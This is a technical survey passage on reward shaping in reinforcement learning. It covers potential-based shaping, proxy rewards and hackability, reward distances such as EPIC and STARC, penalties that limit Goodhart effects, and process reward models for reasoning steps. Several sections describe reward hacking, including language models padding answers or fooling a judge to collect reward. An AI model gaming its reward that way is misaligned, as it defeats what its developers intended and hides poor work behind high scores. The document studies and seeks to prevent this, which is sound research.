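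*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the worthless exit at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Giving no shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work. If the state just before exit B has a potential of 8, the agent collects 8 on entering it and keeps it. The final move needs a shaping reward of −8 to cancel this, and setting the end potential to zero provides it.

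The same rule applies to time limits. If the corridor agent runs out of time at position 2 and the potential there stays at 6, its return is −994 instead of −1,000. The shaped reward would then rank this failure above running out of time at position 0, although the two are equally bad. Position 2 can keep its usual potential in episodes that merely pass through it. (This is another reason to include the number of moves left in the state.)

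Potential-based shaping also preserves Nash equilibria when several agents are learning. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Grześ shows that this result also depends on how episodes end, because a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by using the agent's latest estimates of how good each state is. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

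$$F_t=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s).$$

Each state's potential has to be the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves on its next move. Suppose an agent arrives in a state with a potential of 5, and the programmer lowers the potential to 2 before the agent's next move. Ignoring discounting, arriving adds 5 to the agent's total reward but leaving subtracts only 2, so the agent keeps an extra 3. If the programmer makes the change when the agent isn't in that state, the amounts still cancel.

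Many algorithms store old transitions and train on them repeatedly, which makes this mistake easy to make. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating stored rewards. Recomputing only the potential of the state the agent entered breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials with the current function is valid potential-based shaping at that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it handles them.

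Bahrpeyma also warns against reading too much into the 2012 result when the potential depends on the learner. If the potential is computed from the agent's current value estimates, the result applies to a larger process whose state includes those estimates, so it doesn't automatically follow that the original task's optimal policies remain optimal.

### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to score a state. In 2003 Wiewiora and colleagues allowed the potential to depend on the action as well:

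$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).$$

When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping shifts each action's value by $-\Phi(s,a)$. This shift differs between actions, so it can change which one has the highest value. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, by picking the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the shaped value. The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ alone.

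In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that was supposed to make this correction unnecessary. An adviser could reward any action in any state, and the algorithm learned a potential whose shaping reward gradually came to equal the advice. They argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent could ignore the potential when choosing actions.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this is wrong. The correction has to use the current potential, which stops being zero as soon as learning begins. The method was also suspect because, once the shaping reward equals the advice, the agent is maximising the original reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can change the best policy.

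Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a four-square grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent did not settle on the best policy, even when they made it explore more. Adding the right correction fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal. Because the potential kept changing, the correction was larger than the shaping the agent had received earlier, and the difference penalized the recommended actions.

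Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent separately learns the value of its actions under the original reward and their value according to the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero. Good advice sped up learning in a 20×20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the four-square grid, the agent also recovered from bad advice.

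The comparison is a little generous, though, because Behboudian and colleagues tuned how quickly the advice faded. In the four-square grid, the best settings faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to try several settings to choose between them.

Fading also fails when an agent needs the extra reward throughout training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, though the bonus can also distract them. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used this game to compare several ways of adding an exploration bonus without changing the best policy. When they faded the bonus out over the first half of training, the agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus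 approached zero and never recovered.

Methods closer to potential-based shaping did no better. One of them lets the agent collect exploration bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the end. Because later rewards are discounted more, the final penalty has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels. With a discount of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times their discounted sum. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus uncorrected, even though only the corrected versions offer a guarantee about the best policy.

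Forbes and colleagues' method corrects the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's estimate of whether an action is better or worse than its policy's average on the game's score. If the bonus makes an action estimated to be worse look at least as good as the average, the method lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If the bonus makes a good action look bad, the method raises the bonus. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods don't allow.

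All three versions tested scored higher than the earlier methods for preserving the best policy. A version that phased in the correction gradually also beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin. These results don't contradict the converse of the 1999 theorem, because the corrections depend on value estimates for the particular game. But the guarantee is more fragile than that of ordinary potential-based shaping, which holds even when the potential is completely wrong. This method needs reasonably accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on stable policies.

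### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains both why a bad potential does no permanent harm and why it can waste a lot of training. The argument concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns $Q(s,a)$. After each move it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

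where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Compare two agents. One gets shaping rewards. The other gets none, but every entry in its table starts higher by $\Phi(s)$. If both have the same experience, the bracket for the second agent contains

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big)-\big(Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big),$$

which equals the shaped agent's bracket exactly. The two tables therefore change by the same amounts and always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing them. That includes agents that always take the best-looking action, those that occasionally pick at random, and those that favour actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value.

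In this setting, a potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. If the guess is too low, the number of steps the agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If it is too high and the environment is deterministic, the growth is only polynomial, because actions turn out worse than expected and the agent keeps trying others. The exact equivalence between shaping and a first guess holds for a fixed potential and a table of values. It doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, where updating one state's estimate also changes the estimates for others.

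Even with the ideal potential, shaping can fail if the initial Q-values are badly chosen. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal values as the potential in a 25×25 grid with a reward only at the goal. The agent hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, but starting them at zero worked much better. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than it is, so the agent has to try all of them, often repeatedly. If the values start at −1, a mediocre action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent sticks with it.

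Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the agent makes progress. With a discount of 0.99, for example, moving from a state with a potential of 100 to one with a potential of 101 gives a shaping reward of $0.99\times101-100=-0.01$. At this discount, the potential must rise by more than about 1% for the reward to be positive. The theorem still holds because later rewards make up for the penalty, but an inexperienced agent reacts to the rewards it has seen so far.

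Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This doesn't change the preferences between non-terminal states, and it can compensate for unsuitable starting values or a constant penalty per move. In a grid with a discount of 0.95, a penalty of 1 per move and starting values of zero, the constant is −20. But any ending then gives a shaping reward of roughly 20, because the potential rises from about −20 to zero. Some runs learned the task quickly, but others kept returning to places where an earlier episode had run out of time. Enough exploration would eventually have corrected this. The guarantee requires zero potential at the time limit, but here that made learning less reliable.

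### Tests on simulated robots

Most early successes with potential-based shaping came from grids and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn on command, using ten leg joints. The original reward covered following commands, moving smoothly and not falling. They compared this reward with two ways of adding terms for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. Direct shaping rewarded these qualities on every step. Potential-based shaping used them as potentials, so the robot gained reward when they improved and lost reward when they got worse.

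Averaged over ten runs of each, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher return on the original reward. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. The larger benefit appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. The potential-based rewards remained useful over a much wider range than the direct ones. Large direct rewards made the robot worse at the original task. For example, a strong reward for staying upright made it less likely to lean into turns.

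The robots' heights differed in the same way. The average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the suggested 0.6, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping let the robot use the suggestion during learning without holding it to that height afterwards.

However, Jeon and colleagues gave up the strict guarantee. They trained with a discount of 0.99 but left it out of the shaping reward because including it made learning unstable. As a result, the robot also received 1% of each potential as a direct bonus on every step. Their results support a method that nearly meets the theorem's conditions and suggest that meeting them exactly can be worse in practice.

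The results also show that shaping can affect what a robot learns without changing the best policy. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inwards, which probably helped them avoid falling early in training but caused trouble in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential-based shaping most likely did so by steering training away from a habit that was hard to unlearn, although the small leftover bonus may have contributed.

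More recently, researchers have used language models that can interpret images to supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), such a model labels which of two pictures of a robot's surroundings is closer to a goal described in a sentence. Müller and Kudenko train a smaller network to predict these labels and use its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. Each time they retrain the network, they recompute both potentials in every stored transition.

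The tests covered seven tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a window or a microwave. The models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and their judgements were correct between 48% and 75% of the time. Always choosing the first picture would have been correct 49.5% of the time. Even so, agents learned faster with these judgements than with the sparse reward alone. In the button-pressing task, where 59% of the judgements were correct, they also learned faster than with a dense reward written by people.

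An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns from the same kind of judgements but uses the result directly as a reward. Müller and Kudenko added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F for a fair comparison. RL-VLM-F helped about as much as potential-based shaping in two tasks, but interfered with learning good policies in three others. In the two tasks where the judgements were no better than chance, potential-based shaping still did slightly better than the sparse reward alone, while RL-VLM-F did worse.

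Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model's judgements in a door-opening task with artificial ones of known accuracy. Learning clearly sped up once 60% were correct. When all were wrong, agents at first did worse than those trained on the sparse reward, but they eventually learned to open the door. They then overtook the sparse-reward agents, perhaps because being pushed in the wrong direction made them explore more. The overtaking may be peculiar to this task, but the theorem gives reason to expect the recovery, given enough exploration.

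### Language models

The theorem applies to text in much the same way. Suppose a judge scores each partial solution, and the reward for a step is the change in that score. If the programmer sets the final score to zero and doesn't discount rewards, a model can't gain by padding its solution, because a step that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing. A step that fools the judge earns a reward, but the drop to zero at the end cancels it. If the programmer leaves the final score in place, the model keeps whatever reward it gained by fooling the judge.

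Potential-based shaping has no effect with the basic form of GRPO. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes each answer's total reward by the same amount, $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, and GRPO removes this change when it subtracts the group's average.

The potential can affect training only if each token gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Without discounting, the rewards from a given point on add up to the final reward minus the potential at that point. A model therefore gets more credit for reaching a right answer from an unpromising partial solution than from a nearly finished one. As Jeon and colleagues note, this shaping doesn't change the true advantages or the policy gradient, the average direction in which training should move the policy. It can only change how noisy the estimates of that direction are.

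Normalising the step scores can undo the cancellation. The denser version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts an average from each step's score before adding the scores up. Unless that average is zero, the total depends on the number of steps. If the average is negative, for example, every extra step raises the total, which again rewards padding.

Another option is to divide the final reward instead of adding to it. Bahrpeyma cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues, who spread the score of a finished response over its tokens. The token rewards still add up to the original score, so every response has the same undiscounted return as before. This method needs no separate potential, but any error in the final score remains.

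## How accurate an approximate reward must be

Potential-based shaping does not correct any errors in the original reward. A designer who suspects such errors will usually try to make the reward more detailed by adding missing terms or correcting the weights. But a correction does not always make the reward safer to optimise, and it can turn a harmless reward into a misleading one.

### A more accurate proxy can be less safe

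Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of rooms, and its return is the sum of their values. Suppose the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] and the designer uses the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms. This proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 3], the same proxy is unsafe. It gives 2 for the attic and bedroom and 1 for the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

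If the true values are again [1, 1.5, 2] and the designer corrects only the bedroom's value, the proxy changes from [1, 1, 1] to [1, 1.5, 1]. The new proxy is closer to the truth, but it wrongly ranks the bedroom above the kitchen. The cruder proxy gave the two rooms equal values, so it didn't rank them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

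$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Ties don't count, so a reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial.

Cleaning every room is the best policy under all the proxies above and under the true values. The wrong rankings matter when the robot doesn't clean every room, for example because it only has time for either the kitchen or the two other rooms.

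### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy in this example is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, while the proxy assigns 1 to each. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom with a one-in-five chance, has a lower true return of 1.3 but a higher proxy return of 1.2.

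Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. A proxy is therefore hackable even if its only flaw is that it rates some policies equally when the objective ranks them differently, unless it rates every policy equally.

The reason is that return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action:

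$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy is then a point in space, each reward is an arrow, and the return measures how far the point lies along the arrow. Take two arrows $r_1$ and $r_2$ of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, and move the policy in the direction $r_1-r_2$. The two returns change by

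$$r_1\cdot(r_1-r_2)=1-\cos\theta,\qquad r_2\cdot(r_1-r_2)=-(1-\cos\theta).$$

Each reward can be drawn as an arrow that includes only the part of the reward that affects differences between policies. Unless the angle between the two arrows is zero, there is a direction in which one return rises and the other falls. A policy that gives every action some probability can always move a little in this direction by adjusting those probabilities.

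Because the argument needs only small adjustments, it also applies to many restricted sets of policies. The problem remains even if we consider only policies within some margin of the best one, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that any reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently. Rotating the reward vector until it is about to reverse the order of two policies gives such a partner, because the two policies then tie and unhackability allows ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, omitted from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal, with no non-trivial ranking in between. The finite case offers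 little reassurance in practice, since most training adjusts probabilities gradually.

However, a hackable pair of rewards may not lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies that do well on the objective and badly on the proxy, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only reversals above a certain size, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. They still recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

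### Which changes are harmless

Some changes to a reward do no harm, but this depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes leave various results of a reward untouched. The table combines their findings with a later result on the ranking of all policies:

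| Change to the reward | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies | Same best policies in a new environment | Same behaviour of a learner that randomises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |

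The last column covers learners that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Doubling every reward makes such a learner choose the better actions more often, even though the ranking of policies stays the same.

Redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, is easy to overlook. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so the two rewards are interchangeable. But if the environment changes so that the action always leads to B, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of every action change, a redistribution that was harmless before could make any policy look optimal.

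*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. Together with the theorem on hackability, this means that the only non-trivial safe proxies over all stochastic policies are the objective itself and rewards that differ from it only by these three changes.

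### How distances between rewards bound the loss

An approximate reward can rarely match its objective exactly, so the size of the harm from a small mismatch matters. The usual measure is regret, the true return lost by using one policy instead of a better one.

Comparing two rewards number by number doesn't predict regret. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every number but no ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close and rank all policies in opposite orders. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore proposed a distance called EPIC, which ignores harmless changes. It first replaces each reward by

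$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. This removes any potential-based shaping. For example, raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by 1, but it lowers the average that the formula subtracts by 1 too. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

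Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises reward $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, its regret under $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. $K$ measures how poorly the sample covers what the two optimal policies do, and it is large if they often make transitions that are rare in the sample.

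This guarantee is numerically weak. An 8×8 grid with four actions and no randomness has 256 possible transitions, so a uniform sample gives $K=256$. If the discount is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, the reward's size is 1 and the bound is 409,600 times the distance. But no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 1/2,000, which requires a correlation above about 0.9999995. Actual regret may be far smaller than the bound.

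Gleave and colleagues also point out a weakness in the more common way of evaluating a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and observe what the agent does. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, so nothing looks wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

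STARC, the family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose, removes redistribution as well as shaping and scaling, and in effect measures the angle between the two arrows. For any two policies such that $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the loss from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

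where $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, so that some such pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC lacks this property, because two rewards that rank all policies identically can still be some distance apart.

In tests with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the estimates ranked the three rewards correctly even though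 their values were inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when the sample contains few of the possible transitions.

By these measures, adding detail to a reward makes it safer in the worst case if the detail reduces the angle between that reward and the true one. An individual correction may not help, and the designer usually can't measure the angle without already knowing the true reward.

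### Why low error on the training data isn't enough

A learned reward's accuracy is usually measured by its average error on data like its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues show that a low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

A reward model can have a small average error on its training data but a large one on the answers of a policy optimised against it. Suppose the true quality of answers lies between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores all of them correctly except for one kind of worthless answer, which it scores 10. If such answers make up one in 10,000 of the training data, the average error is only 0.001. But a policy that fully optimises this reward produces only these answers, so the average error on its output is 10. The same can happen for any target training error above zero if the overrated answers are rare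 enough.

If every possible answer makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, the average error under any policy is guaranteed to be at most the training error divided by $p$. In the example, this bound is $0.001\times10{,}000=10$, which equals the error that occurred. A low training error is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest answer the trained policy might give. For long texts, that frequency is practically zero.

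Even moderate optimisation changes which errors matter. A common way of training language models gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. With $\beta=1$, overrating an answer by 5 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by about 148. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary regression error is the wrong measure for a reward model because it doesn't account for this exponential.

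### Limiting how far the policy moves

The results so far concern the worst case. They don't show whether a flawed reward is safe if training only partly optimizes it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gradually increased how strongly an agent optimised a proxy reward, using random rewards in small environments. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. When the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, moving the policy's visit counts in the proxy's direction at first raises both returns. But visit counts have limits. Once the policy reaches one, it has to move along the boundary instead, which may lower the true return.

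This suggests a rule for when to stop training. If the current direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's arrow, the proxy return rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate. A true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy can be falling only if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. For example, if the designer knows that the true reward is within 30 degrees of the proxy, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in visit counts falls below half its maximum.

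The rule kept the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. The rule gives no protection if the designer underestimates the angle.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that unhackability is too strict a requirement. Designers choose a proxy because it works for familiar behaviour, so Laidlaw et al. require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations that a known base policy encounters. They count a policy as hacking the proxy only if it does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

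Their main theorem limits the damage. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $\Delta$ be the gain over that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is $r$, a policy can gain at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the error. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. If the divergence is 4, the proxy gain has to exceed 1.2 before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

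Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for this divergence during training. They compared it with the usual penalty for language models, which uses the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the new action probabilities to the old ones. These are the median true returns, with higher numbers being better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood sugar (thousands) | Language model | Tomato-watering grid |
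|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

The blood-sugar task shows why it can help to penalise changes in the states a policy visits instead of changes in its actions. Here the proxy rewards cheaper treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health, while Pan and colleagues' version reverses these roles. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

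The results are strong evidence that a flawed proxy can be useful. But each penalised entry uses the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a designer who can't measure that reward would have no way to identify. The chi-squared penalty also achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that the true reward made possible in the pandemic task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same idea of correlation, but trains the policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

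*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty works when very large reward errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution) but can fail when they are more common (a heavy-tailed one). Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless answer once in a billion times and the trained model writes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000, the average reward still rises by about 10, while the other 99% of answers are no better than before. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 316, so a penalty on it would be much harder to outweigh. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models looked light-tailed, but warn that future sources of reward may differ.

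Similar limits apply to a simple alternative to training, which is to sample $n$ finished answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen answer outscores a fresh one with probability $n/(n+1)$, while the worst-case regret grows at least roughly in proportion to the reward model's error times $\sqrt n$. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises that probability from 80% to 94% but doubles the lower bound on worst-case regret.

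The paper's remedy is to add noise to the selection. If the reward errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and the noise has scale $\sigma$, the reward model's average overestimate of the chosen answer approaches $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ as the number of sampled answers $n$ grows, instead of increasing without limit. The noise also lowers the win rate, which never exceeds about 76% when $\sigma=\sigma_r$, however large $n$ is.

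### Correcting the reward where the policy goes

Designers can also keep correcting the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the original data, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't correct the score of an answer that is missing from the data.

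Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect new data instead. They train a policy on the designer's proxy and ask whether its behaviour is better or worse than a reference policy's. They use the answers to learn a correction, which they add to the proxy. The method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranked a pair of behaviours correctly. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour, since most known cases of hacking involve rewards that are too high. In the traffic task, this would mean penalising cars that stop on the slip road and leaving the rest of the speed reward as it is.

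Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method uses comparisons to correct a flawed proxy reward. On Pan and colleagues' reward-hacking tasks, it matched or beat all the alternatives tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, and human judges might be less reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a variant of the method in small environments where the true return is a linear function of known features. The bound is the same, up to a constant factor, as the one for an earlier method that learns from comparisons without a proxy, so the evidence that starting from a flawed proxy saves effort comes from the experiments, where correcting a few transitions was often enough.

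## What a score on a reasoning step measures

Asking how accurate a reward is makes sense only once we know what it is supposed to measure, and for reasoning steps designers have disagreed about that. The number that a process reward model gives a step may stand for any of these quantities:

- *Correctness* is whether the step is valid, given the steps before it.
- *The chance of success* is how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer if it continues from here.
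- *Progress* is how much the step raised or lowered that chance.

Let the final reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\mu$ be the policy that continues the solution. The chance of success after step $a$ in state $s$ is then $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the chance before it is $V^\mu(s)$, and progress is the advantage

$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s).$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving an algebra problem from where it stands. Its next step might be any of these:

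| Next step | Correct? | Chance afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finds a helpful substitution | Yes | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Expands a product into an unmanageable expression | Yes | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Makes a sign error that the model usually notices later | No | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A score for correctness is the same for the first three steps, although one of them makes a right answer much less likely. A score for the chance of success ranks the sign error above the valid expansion and gives 0.6 to a step that does nothing.

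### Correctness, as people label it

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that is wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues trained a process reward model on the 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, that remained after cleaning.

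They also trained an outcome reward model. Its training labels come only from final answers, but it makes a prediction after each step, so its score on a step estimates the chance that the final answer will be right.

In the experiments, the solver learned either from human-written solutions or, after seeing five worked examples, from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. At test time it wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was chosen either by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

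| Solver learned from | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

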